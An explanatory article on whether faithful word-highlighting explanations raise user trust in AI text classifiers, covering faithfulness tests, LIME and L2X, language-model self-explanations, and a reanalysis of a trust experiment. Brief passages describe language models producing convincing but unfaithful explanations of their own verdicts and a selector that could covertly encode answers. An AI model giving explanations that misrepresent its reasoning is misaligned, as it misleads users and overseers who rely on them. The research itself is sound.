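# Do faithful word-highlighting explanations raise user trust in an AI classifier?

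## Highlighted words, trust and reliance: what the question asks

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. A mail service uses one to separate spam from ordinary messages, and a moderator may use one to find offensive posts. The simplest classifiers have two categories. For example, one might label a film review "positive" or "negative" without giving a reason.

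A highlighting explanation colours the words in the text that most influenced the verdict. Here is an invented review, with the coloured words in bold:

> The plot wanders and the ending is a mess, but the two leads are **wonderful**, the score is **gorgeous** and I **loved** every minute.

The verdict is "positive". If the colours are accurate, the user learns that these three words mostly determined it, but not how the program combines words or how often it gets reviews wrong. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, call this kind of display a minimal explanation, because it links input to output and leaves out the classifier's inner structure. In their experiment, they coloured four words per tweet, in tweets that averaged 14 or 15 words.

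Designers expected highlighted words to make people trust classifiers more. It is hard to tell whether they do, because researchers have measured trust in different ways and compared highlights with different alternatives.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. The three words in the film review are plausible, since most readers would have picked them too, but whether they are faithful depends on the program. If the display took its words from a ready-made list of praise, while the classifier reacted to "score", which happened to appear mostly in favourable reviews during training, the user would see the same three words even though they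 had nothing to do with the verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility without faithfulness with a program that has a second program attached. The second program learns from explanations that people wrote and generates similar ones, which need not reflect what the first program computed.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the reverse case in a real classifier. The paper introduced LIME, a method for finding the words behind a single verdict, and applied it to a support vector machine, a pre-neural type of model, that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" by their individual words. The classifier was right on 94% of posts outside its training set. Yet for one post the decisive words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. These words look absurd as reasons, but the classifier was using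 them. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) tested neural networks of the time by deleting the least important word from an input, then the next, for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model had to judge how a second sentence related to a first, which described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. It labelled "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction, and kept that label when only the word "dancing" remained. Crowd workers were also shown such leftover words next to words that had survived random deletion, and for the contradiction cases their preferences split almost exactly in half. A leftover word like "dancing" is faithful in the limited sense that it is enough to produce the same label, but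 readers are unlikely to accept it as a reason for that label.

The mismatch that most worries Jacovi and Goldberg is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes how the program made the prediction. They also show why good decisions by users cannot prove that an explanation is faithful. A display could colour random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the predictions shown with coloured content words, and they would make better decisions, even though the colours reflect nothing about how the classifier works.

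The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations matters more now that language models can write fluent reasons for their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human ratings may pull such reasons towards what people find convincing and away from what produced the answer. Researchers also have no agreed way to check faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they still rely on indirect tests whose conclusions vary with the task and the model.

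### Why designers expected trust to rise

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people who do not trust a model will not use it. They give the example of a doctor whose software predicts flu, a prediction that is hard to act on by itself. If the software also shows that "sneeze" and "headache" counted for flu and "no fatigue" counted against it, the doctor can compare those reasons with medical knowledge to decide whether to accept the result. Some earlier evidence also supported their argument, since explanations had increased people's acceptance of film recommendations. But they add a condition, saying that explanations help in getting people to trust machine learning "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible".

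Other writers dropped the condition. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) describes several ways explanations were supposed to work, such as giving the person and the program some common ground, and finds that they all assume we trust what we understand. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) call the expectation that explanations increase trust the "explainability-trust hypothesis" and describe the evidence for it as mixed or inconclusive.

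Raising trust is also a questionable goal. Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, and Visser and colleagues stress that trust can be high when trustworthiness is low. Someone who knew only the newsgroup classifier's 94% figure would be inclined to trust it. Seeing "Posting" and "Host" highlighted would rightly lower that trust, because those words will not help with text from anywhere else, so the explanation would have been useful. Ribeiro and colleagues make this point about their own example, but Visser and colleagues find that later work mostly stressed using explanations to show people when a prediction is correct.

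A user who trusts a classifier less overall will reject more of its mistakes but also more of its correct verdicts. Designers should want people to follow the classifier only when it is correct, and a single trust score cannot show whether they do.

### Stated trust and following

Stated trust is the trust people report in a questionnaire. Papenmeier and colleagues, for example, measured it by averaging the answers to 19 questions on matters such as the system's reliability and predictability. The "following rate" is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the classifier's. Researchers often treat it as a behavioural sign of trust, and some call it the agreement fraction.

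*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues for keeping trust and reliance separate, because trust is an attitude, best measured by questionnaire, and reliance is a behaviour, best measured from records of what people do. The two can easily diverge. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also matter. A moderator with 400 posts to clear before lunch may accept the verdicts of a classifier he thinks is poor. The measures also differ in scope, since a questionnaire at the end of a session covers the whole system, whereas people follow or override one verdict at a time.

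The following rate includes people who would have agreed with the classifier anyway. Most people would call the invented review positive without any help, so matching the classifier on that review is no sign of trust. Some researchers therefore ask for an answer first, then show the verdict and count how often people switch to it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several studies that use this "switch fraction". But Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may cling to their first answer, and that in many real jobs nobody writes down an independent answer before the software gives one. Chance agreement is less of a problem when two groups judge the same texts, because it should be about equal in both. A difference in their following rates then still reflects what the experimenter changed.

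A following rate also leaves open whether the verdicts that people followed were correct. For a two-way choice there are four possibilities:

| | Person follows the verdict | Person overrides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier is right** | Appropriate reliance: correct answer | Under-reliance: wrong answer |
| **Classifier is wrong** | Over-reliance: wrong answer | Appropriate reliance: correct answer |

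Over-reliance is following the classifier when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is usually judged case by case, but Schoeffer and colleagues also apply the term to a person's total, when someone follows more verdicts than the classifier gets right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, 13 of which counted over-reliance as agreement with incorrect advice. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

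Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice or overrides incorrect advice. Both lead to a correct answer, so the rate of appropriate reliance equals the person's accuracy, as *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) observes. But a single accuracy figure can hide a gain in one behavior and a loss in the other, so newer work such as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the rate of each separately.

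### Raised compared with what?

In an invented example, people rate their trust in a classifier at 3.1 out of 5 when they see faithful highlights, 3.4 when they see only the verdict, and 2.6 when they see random highlights. One researcher could correctly report that faithful highlights raise trust compared with random ones, and another that they lower it compared with the verdict alone.

The comparison closest to a designer's decision is between people who see the classifier's verdict with highlights and people who see the verdict alone (the no-explanation condition). Everything else is the same for both groups, so a difference between them comes from the highlights.

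Comparing faithful highlights with random ones tests only whether it matters which words the display colours. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues made requests of people, with or without giving a reason. People complied more often when given a reason, and an empty reason worked nearly as well as a real one, until complying had more serious consequences. Coloured words might likewise raise trust simply because they look like a reason. If faithful and random highlights raise trust equally, people are probably not responding to the content of the highlights.

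Other experiments compare different kinds of explanation. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to approve or reject loans with advice from a model built on decision trees. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw how much weight the model gave to each fact about a loan, and a third saw the predicted profit or loss from each choice. Including the first group allowed the study to test whether either explanation was better than none, as well as which of the two was better.

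The last comparison is with people who work without AI, and *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) includes it. It shows whether the verdict and explanation together help, but not what the explanation contributed, because a good verdict can improve decisions by itself. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) addresses this by revealing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages. Stated trust cannot be compared with a no-AI group, since people cannot rate a classifier they have never used.

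### When following more often helps

Suppose highlights do make people follow a classifier more often. Some arithmetic shows when that improves their decisions. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the classifier is right. People follow it at rate *r* when it is right and at rate *w* when it is wrong. They get a case right either by following a correct verdict, which happens in *p·r* of all cases, or by overriding a wrong one, which happens in (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one always leaves the right one. So:

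**accuracy = *p·r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*)**

If highlights raise *r* and *w* by the same amount *d*, people gain *p·d* from the extra correct verdicts they follow and lose (1 − *p*)·*d* from the extra wrong ones. The net change is *d*(2*p* − 1), which is positive only if *p* is above one half. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same factor, 2*p* − 1, for the special case where people cannot tell right verdicts from wrong ones, so *r* and *w* are equal.

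For example, people judging reviews without highlights might follow 75% of the classifier's correct verdicts and 45% of its wrong ones, and highlights might raise both rates by ten percentage points.

| Classifier | Display | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.8 | Verdict only | 60 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 71 |
| *p* = 0.8 | With highlights | 68 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 77 |
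| *p* = 0.4 | Verdict only | 30 of 40 | 33 of 60 | 63 |
| *p* = 0.4 | With highlights | 34 of 40 | 27 of 60 | 61 |

The same change in behaviour gains six correct decisions with the first classifier and loses two with the second. Even with the first classifier, people have become no better at spotting errors. They now accept 11 wrong verdicts, up from 9, and would have scored 80 by accepting every verdict unread.

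The two rates need not move together. Ideally, highlights would raise *r* and lower *w*, which would improve accuracy whatever the value of *p*. But when the classifier is mostly correct, *w* can rise a lot without lowering accuracy. With *p* at 0.8, highlights could add 5 points to *r* and 20 points to *w*, and accuracy would not change.

Schoeffer and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show that people can reach the same accuracy by relying on a classifier in very different ways. The classifier is right 70% of the time, and people who blindly follow half its predictions are right 50% of the time. Two different explanations each raise their accuracy to 60%. With one, people follow only 30% of the predictions, all of them correct. With the other, they follow 90%, and the 10% they override were all correct.

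Here *p* is the share of correct verdicts among the cases people face, and experimenters usually choose those cases. In the loan study by Jakubik and colleagues, the model was 85% accurate overall, but it was right on only 8 of the 12 applications that participants judged. The factor 2*p* − 1 was therefore 0.33 instead of 0.70, so an equal rise in both following rates would have improved decisions less than half as much in the experiment as in ordinary use.

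## How decisive words are found and tested for faithfulness

To test how faithful highlights affect trust, researchers must first find the words that drove each verdict, which is harder for some classifiers than for others.

### Reading weights off a linear model

A linear classifier stores a number, called a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. Logistic regression, a common kind, adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the sum *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose it has these weights for the words in the invented film review: "loved" +1.3, "wonderful" +1.2, "gorgeous" +1.0, "wanders" −0.8, "mess" −1.2, and zero for everything else. The sum is 1.5, so the probability of "positive" is 0.82. To show the decisive words, a display only has to colour those with the largest positive weights.

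In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) used logistic regression as a yardstick for other ways of finding decisive words, because its weights give each word's exact contribution. Papenmeier and colleagues took highlights directly from the weights of their medium-accuracy classifier. They had crudely lowered its accuracy to 76% by replacing every positive weight with +1 and every negative weight with −1, so the weights could no longer be used to rank one offensive word above another.

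Weights are faithful only to the model they come from. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) trained a logistic regression on online comments and used its weights to highlight toxic words. But the verdict shown on screen came from a neural network, so the highlights did not necessarily match it, as the paper points out.

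### Working backwards from a neural network

In a neural network, the effect of a word such as "loved" depends on the words around it, so the network has no single weight for it. The simplest way to estimate a word's effect is to delete the word and measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls. LIME, the method behind the "Posting" and "Host" example, deletes many random combinations of words and fits a small linear model to the results.

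Nguyen compared methods for finding decisive words by deleting words in order of their estimated importance until the verdict changed. For a small neural network judging film reviews, random deletion had to remove 68% of the words on average. Deleting the words that mattered most one at a time took only 6%. LIME needed 20% with 500 altered copies of each review and 7% with 5,000, so its explanations are noticeably less faithful when they are based on fewer copies.

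Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the network's output. It divides the output score among the units in the layer below, according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until every input word has a share. This is fast, but it requires access to the network's internals.

### L2X: learning which words to select

For their most accurate classifier, a convolutional neural network, Papenmeier and colleagues used L2X, short for "learning to explain". Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced the method, which leaves the classifier untouched and trains two more networks:

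1. A selector reads the whole text and scores every word.
2. The *k* highest-scoring words stay, and zeros replace the rest.
3. A predictor receives only those *k* words and guesses what the classifier said about the full text.
4. Training adjusts both networks to improve the guesses.

After training, the selector processes each new text once and highlights the *k* words it ranks highest. LIME has to run the classifier thousands of times for each text.

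The quantity that L2X tries to maximise is the mutual information between the selected words *X_S* and the classifier's output *Y*, which measures how much knowing the words reduces uncertainty about the output:

**I(*X_S*; *Y*) = E[log P(*Y* | *X_S*) − log P(*Y*)]**

Here E is the average over texts and outputs. The choice of words does not affect P(*Y*), so only the first term matters. Nobody can compute that term directly for a complicated classifier, so L2X uses the predictor's own probability, Q(*Y* | *X_S*), instead. The average of log Q can never exceed the average of log P, so increasing it raises a lower bound on the true value. Ordinary network training also cannot handle the all-or-nothing choice of exactly *k* words, so L2X approximates it with fractional weights during training.

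However, training tunes the selector to the predictor, which is only a stand-in for the classifier. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that the mutual-information interpretation holds only under strict conditions, including that the predictor gives the correct probabilities for the selected words. The selector also has access to the whole text, so it could in principle encode the verdict in its selection, for example by picking commas from negative reviews and full stops from positive ones. The predictor would learn this code, and the highlights would be worthless as explanations.

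One way to test faithfulness is to give the original classifier only the selected words and check whether its prediction changes. Chen and colleagues did this with ten words from each film review, where the reviews averaged 231 words. The classifier made the same prediction for just over 90% of the reviews. Crowd workers who saw only the ten words correctly guessed the classifier's prediction 84% of the time, about as often as people who read the full reviews.

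### Selecting first, then classifying

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed a different design in 2016, in which a selector passes only some of the words to a classifier. The two train together, so the selector learns which words help the classifier answer correctly. Unlike the predictor in L2X, this classifier produces the verdict that the user sees.

In *ERASER*, a collection of datasets and tests for highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) treat such models as faithful by construction because we know exactly which words the classifier had. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the selector chose those words, and the loophole in L2X exists here too. The design can also reduce accuracy. In their film-review test, a model of this kind scored 0.91 on F1, a measure of accuracy, while one that read whole reviews scored 0.97. The gap was wider on checking factual claims, 0.72 against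 0.87.

A classifier needs only enough evidence to classify a comment, so a selector might pick out just one insult in a comment that contains five. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues used a model with an adversarial component that pushed the selector to include all the words that looked toxic. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a similar method, in which an extra network is trained to predict the answer from the unselected words while the selector is trained to make that prediction fail.

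The toxicity experiment by Carton and colleagues included these full highlights and a "partial" version that kept only the passage most useful for the prediction. When the model classified a comment as harmless, it tended to highlight nothing, so users had to treat the lack of highlighting as the explanation.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues score highlights with two subtractions. Let *x* be the full text, *r* the highlighted words, and *x* \ *r* the text without them. Then *m*(*x*), *m*(*r*) and *m*(*x* \ *r*) are the probabilities the classifier assigns, given each of these inputs, to the verdict it reached on the full text.

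**sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)**

**comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* \ *r*)**

Sufficiency measures how much confidence the classifier loses when only the highlighted words remain, so, confusingly, a low score suggests a faithful explanation. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence it loses when those words are removed, so a high score suggests one.

With the weights above, the invented review gives these results:

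| Words the classifier receives | Sum of weights | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Only "wonderful", "gorgeous", "loved" | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Everything except those three | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Only "loved" | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| Everything except "loved" | 0.2 | 0.55 |

For the three-word highlight, sufficiency is 0.82 − 0.97 = −0.15 and comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70. Removing those words changes the verdict to "negative". For "loved" alone, sufficiency is good at 0.03, but comprehensiveness is only 0.27, and removing the word doesn't change the verdict. Highlighting only "loved" would pass the sufficiency test but leave out two other words that mattered nearly as much.

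The score is negative because cutting the review down to its praise also removed "wanders" and "mess". Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, give a real example in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" made a model more confident of a positive verdict than the full sentence did. They conclude that sufficiency captures the influence of the words left out, and that it is not very informative about highlights except in comparison with others.

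DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with random rankings of the words in film reviews, averaging the scores over highlights of several lengths. LIME scored 0.19 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency, while the random rankings scored 0.06 and 0.33.

Measuring how closely highlights match the ones people would choose cannot replace these tests. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on English social media posts, training a separate classifier for each. Attention weights, which control how much each word feeds into a network's calculations, overlapped most with human highlights. But removing the words picked by integrated gradients, a method that tracks how the output changes as the input goes gradually from blank to the full text, lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.74, compared with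 0.60 for attention weights.

### Why random words did so well

Label agreement is a yes-or-no version of sufficiency. It is the share of texts that get the same verdict when the classifier receives only the highlighted words. Papenmeier and colleagues used it to check their highlights before showing them to anyone:

| Classifier | Four selected words | Four random words | One selected word | One random word |
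|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 97% accurate | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Logistic regression, 76% accurate | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Neural network trained on swapped labels, 3% accurate | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The selected words easily pass the faithfulness test, and even one word is nearly always enough. This is almost automatic for the logistic regression, because when every weight is +1 or −1, a single word that favors the predicted class will usually give the same prediction.

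Randomly drawn words reached an agreement of 0.74. Guessing would have scored 0.50, because half the tweets were offensive and half were not. The rest comes from the tweets being short. Four words out of 14 or 15 is more than a quarter of the text, so a random draw will often include a word that matters.

As a rough model, suppose a tweet has 15 words, including two that would each settle the verdict alone, and that the classifier repeats its earlier verdict half the time when it sees neither. Four random words include at least one of the two with probability 1 − (11 × 10)/(15 × 14) = 0.48, so expected agreement is 0.48 + 0.52/2 = 0.74. For one random word, expected agreement is 0.57. The neural network's actual figures were 0.74 and 0.58. The result is the same if only offensive tweets contain telltale words and the classifier says "not offensive" whenever it finds none.

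So the "low-fidelity" condition still included some faithful highlights. For this model, about half of the tweets with telltale words had at least one of them highlighted. This weakens the comparison with the "high-fidelity" condition, because people might trust the two displays equally only because the random highlights included many of the right words.

The faithfulness of the random highlights also varied between participants, because each participant saw one of ten sets of 15 tweets. For the most accurate classifier, the random words reached 0.93 agreement in one set, which made them nearly as faithful as the selected words, but only 0.53 in two others. For the logistic regression, random words averaged 0.64 across the ten sets, well below the 0.77 for the test data as a whole. An experimenter who wanted uninformative highlights would have to choose words that the classifier ignores.

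### Where the tests break down

A word's effect on the verdict can depend on the other words in the text. A network that handles negation will classify "good" as positive and "not good" as negative, so highlighting "good" alone would misrepresent a negative verdict. Highlighting both words is better, but it still does not show that they affected the verdict as a pair. Redundant words are also a problem. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either is enough for a positive verdict, deleting one changes almost nothing, so a method that deletes one word at a time will rate both as unimportant. Chen and colleagues designed L2X to score sets of words together for this reason, whereas LIME and relevance propagation give each word a separate score.

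Cut-down texts are also unlike anything in the training data. Kamp and colleagues note that removing words often leaves ungrammatical fragments, which can make a classifier behave erratically. A fall in confidence might mean that the test removed important evidence, or only that the remaining text made no sense. Confidence can also stay high when it should fall, as it did in the network that called the single word "dancing" a contradiction.

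In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the method of removing words affects the test. They compared each highlight with 50 random selections of the same size, once deleting the unselected words and once replacing them with words from other texts. In their worked example, the highlighted words "gorgeous" and "seductive" in a short film review beat 92% of the random selections under deletion but only 68% under replacement.

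They then tested seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. In 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and highlighting method, the highlighted words did worse than random ones under deletion. The two tests disagreed most for a Llama 3.2 model judging how pairs of sentences relate. Its highlights won 86% of comparisons when the other words were deleted and 43% when they were replaced. A label-agreement figure without a random baseline and a second way of removing words is therefore weak evidence for a model of this kind. The check by Papenmeier and colleagues at least included a random baseline, and it found a large gap between that baseline and the highlighted words.

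### Asking a language model for its own decisive words

A language model can classify a text and then name the words that decided the classification, with no selector or weights, but it may not name the right ones. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the form of the explanation, and advised against trusting such explanations in general.

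Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two Tulu-2 models, built on Llama 2 from 2023, for the single most important word in each of 1,000 tweets. Blanking out that word changed whether the tweet was classified as positive or negative in only 12% of cases for the smaller model and 13% for the larger. These rates are low partly because the classification of most tweets does not depend on one word. When the researchers blanked out every word in turn and kept the most influential, the classification changed in 34% and 30% of cases, about the highest rate that blanking out a single word could achieve. The models' own choices achieved between a third and a half of that rate.

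Training on the words this search found raised the rates on new tweets to 30% and 26%. But when the smaller model sorted news by topic, its rate fell from 25% to 20%.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object to this kind of test. They argue that a large language model may keep predicting a sentiment after every emotional word is removed, refuse to answer when given garbled text, or change its prediction because a comma is missing. These objections are fair, and they make a low score hard to interpret by itself. They do not account for the result from Doi and colleagues, though, because the better words passed the same test far more often.

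Brandl and Eberle (2024) report a more favourable result in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They masked words in film reviews and in news articles about forced labour, and the revised version covers Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The words the models chose influenced the models' classifications at least as much as the words human annotators chose. The first few also mattered more than the top words from relevance propagation, which often gave high scores to formatting markers.

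But the comparison favored the models because it covered only correct verdicts, and the researchers ranked the chosen words by their measured effect before masking them. Masking the same words in random order had a weaker effect. The models could pick out a useful group of words, but the study does not show that they could identify which of those words mattered most.

Larger models may be better at finding the words that decide their verdicts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own verdict changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Editing a text differs from highlighting words in it, but both require the model to identify what its verdict depends on.

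In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on written explanations of decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what the explained model would decide in similar cases. Explanations helped these predicting models close 11% to 37% of the gap between their accuracy without explanations and a perfect score, but 5% to 15% of explanations misled every model that used them. The study found no clear effect of size among proprietary models.

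Luo (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, separates two faults in such explanations: citing factors that had no influence, and omitting factors that did. To fix omissions, Luo deletes from the input whatever the explanation did not cite and then queries the model again, much as in the select-then-classify design. On two datasets and several model families, this gave more faithful explanations than instructing the model to be faithful.

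## An experiment that varied both accuracy and faithfulness

Papenmeier and colleagues first checked that their highlights were faithful, then tested how people responded to them. Their 2019 experiment used three classifiers of offensive tweets, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Each classifier came with faithful highlights, random highlights or none, and each participant saw only one of the nine combinations. The design can show whether faithful highlights raise trust in a bad classifier, and whether random ones reduce deserved trust in a good one.

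The 97% and 3% classifiers were small neural networks, and the 76% one was the logistic regression with flattened weights. The 3% network had learned from swapped labels, so it called nearly every offensive tweet harmless and vice versa. It is a useful extreme case, though nobody would release it, because faithful highlights would be dangerous if they could persuade people to trust even a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time.

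### Fifteen tweets, judged twice

Participants played the social media administrator of a TV channel with an audience aged 15 to 20 and had to decide which tweets were offensive. They received written rules on hateful, pornographic and vulgar language, which included a warning that a text can be offensive without containing any offensive words.

Participants first judged 15 tweets by themselves. Then the scenario introduced an automatic detection system, and they judged the same tweets in a new order with its verdict on screen. The instructions called the second batch only "very similar" to the first so that people would not feel bound to repeat their earlier answers. The verdict and the four highlighted words appeared in red for "offensive" and green for "not offensive". Nobody told participants how accurate the classifier was, so they had to form an impression from those 15 tweets.

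Most participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and received £1.40 for about 12 minutes. Of the 327 who took part, 286 finished the survey and passed an attention check. Papenmeier (2019), in *Trust in automated decision making*, the master's thesis behind the paper, reports groups of 30 to 38 people. (The group sizes add up to 287, so one of the two totals is slightly off.)

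### Two measures of trust

After the second round, participants filled in a published questionnaire on trust in automation, rating 19 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Twelve are about the system itself, such as "The system works reliably" and "The system reacts unpredictably". Of the other seven, two are about the system's developers, two about experience with similar systems, and three about attitudes to automated systems in general. Highlights are unlikely to change the answers to those seven, so averaging all 19 dilutes any effect. If highlights affected only the twelve statements about the system, a fall of 0.3 in the overall average would mean an average fall of about 0.5 on those twelve.

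The trust scores may also be slightly too low. Five statements are negative, and Papenmeier describes reversing their ratings by subtracting them from 5, the maximum. On a scale from 1 to 5, the usual method is to subtract from 6. If the description is exact, someone who ticked the middle box throughout would score about 2.7 instead of 3, so a score that looks like mild distrust may reflect indifference. The differences between groups are unaffected, because every group's score drops by the same amount.

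The second measure was behavioural. People judged each tweet twice, and the researchers counted a changed answer as a sign of trust only if someone gave up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one. A change to a correct answer is harder to interpret, since the person might have read the tweet more carefully the second time. The researchers then divided the number of changes from correct to wrong by the number of tweets that the person had first judged correctly and the classifier got wrong. This switch fraction therefore measures only over-reliance.

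### Stated trust and perceived understanding

The paper gives these average scores:

| Classifier | Highlights | Stated trust | Perceived understanding | Perceived predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | Faithful | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| | Random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| | None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 76% accurate | Faithful | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| | None | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
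| 3% accurate | Faithful | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| | Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| | None | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Accuracy had the largest effect. Without highlights, stated trust fell from 3.0 to 2.6 to 2.0 as the classifiers got worse, and faithful highlights did not raise trust in the worst one. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) similarly found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally had more effect than its confidence on both users' trust and how often they followed its predictions.

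Highlights did not raise stated trust in any of the three classifiers. For the 97% classifier, trust was 0.3 points lower with either kind of highlight than with none. For the 76% classifier, faithful highlights made no difference and random ones lowered trust by 0.4 points.

Three further questions measured perceived understanding. They asked how confident people were that they understood the system's decision about a single tweet, the reason for it, and the important factors behind it. People who saw the 97% classifier without highlights gave the highest scores, even though they had seen no reasons or factors. They probably assumed that the classifier judged tweets much as they did. Compared with no highlights, faithful highlights scored slightly lower for this classifier, slightly higher for the 76% one, and about half a point lower for the 3% one. None of these gaps is large compared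 with the variation in individual answers. According to the thesis's discussion, faithful highlights produced the best understanding score for the 3% classifier, but its table shows they scored lowest, at 2.47 against 2.50 for random highlights and 2.94 for none.

These questions measure how confident people are that they understand the classifier, and that confidence can be mistaken. Someone who sees that the classifier reacted to an odd word may understand it better than before but feel less sure that they do. To measure actual understanding, the researchers would have had to test people, for instance by asking them to predict how the classifier would label new tweets.

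Participants misjudged how predictable the classifiers were. Papenmeier and colleagues point out that the 3% classifier is as predictable as the 97% one, because it nearly always gives the opposite of the right answer. A participant who noticed this could have reversed every verdict and been right almost every time. But participants rated it much less predictable, at about 2 compared with about 3.

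### How solid is the drop from 3.0 to 2.7?

Nine groups make 36 pairs, enough comparisons that some differences will look significant by chance. Papenmeier and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold as the number of tests grows. They divided the usual 0.05 by nine, which gives 0.0056. Dividing by all 36 pairs would have given 0.0014.

The thesis reports that people trusted the 97% classifier without highlights significantly more than any other combination of classifier and highlights, but it used uncorrected significance thresholds of 0.05 and 0.01. In the paper's text, the researchers call the drop in trust significant when random highlights were added to the 76% classifier, but for the 97% classifier they write only that an explanation "decreased the trust".

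Papenmeier also gives the mean and standard deviation for each group, which is enough for a rough check with a t-test. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if highlights made no difference:

| Comparison with no highlights | Change in stated trust | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate, faithful | −0.31 | 0.008 |
| 97% accurate, random | −0.32 | 0.012 |
| 76% accurate, faithful | 0.00 | 0.98 |
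| 76% accurate, random | −0.42 | 0.001 |
| 3% accurate, faithful | −0.10 | 0.41 |
| 3% accurate, random | −0.07 | 0.59 |

On this estimate, the drop from 3.0 to 2.7 with faithful highlights passes the ordinary threshold but narrowly misses the corrected one. The researchers used a different test, Mann–Whitney, which compares ranks instead of averages. Because the margin is so small, their result could fall on either side of the corrected threshold. The evidence is stronger for the drop with random highlights at 76% accuracy, which nearly passes even the threshold for 36 pairs.

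The two groups that saw highlights at 97% accuracy scored almost identically. Combining them and comparing them with the group that saw no highlights gives a p-value of about 0.004, which is better evidence that highlights of any kind lowered trust in this classifier. But nobody planned this comparison, and combining groups after seeing that they match makes a result look stronger than it is.

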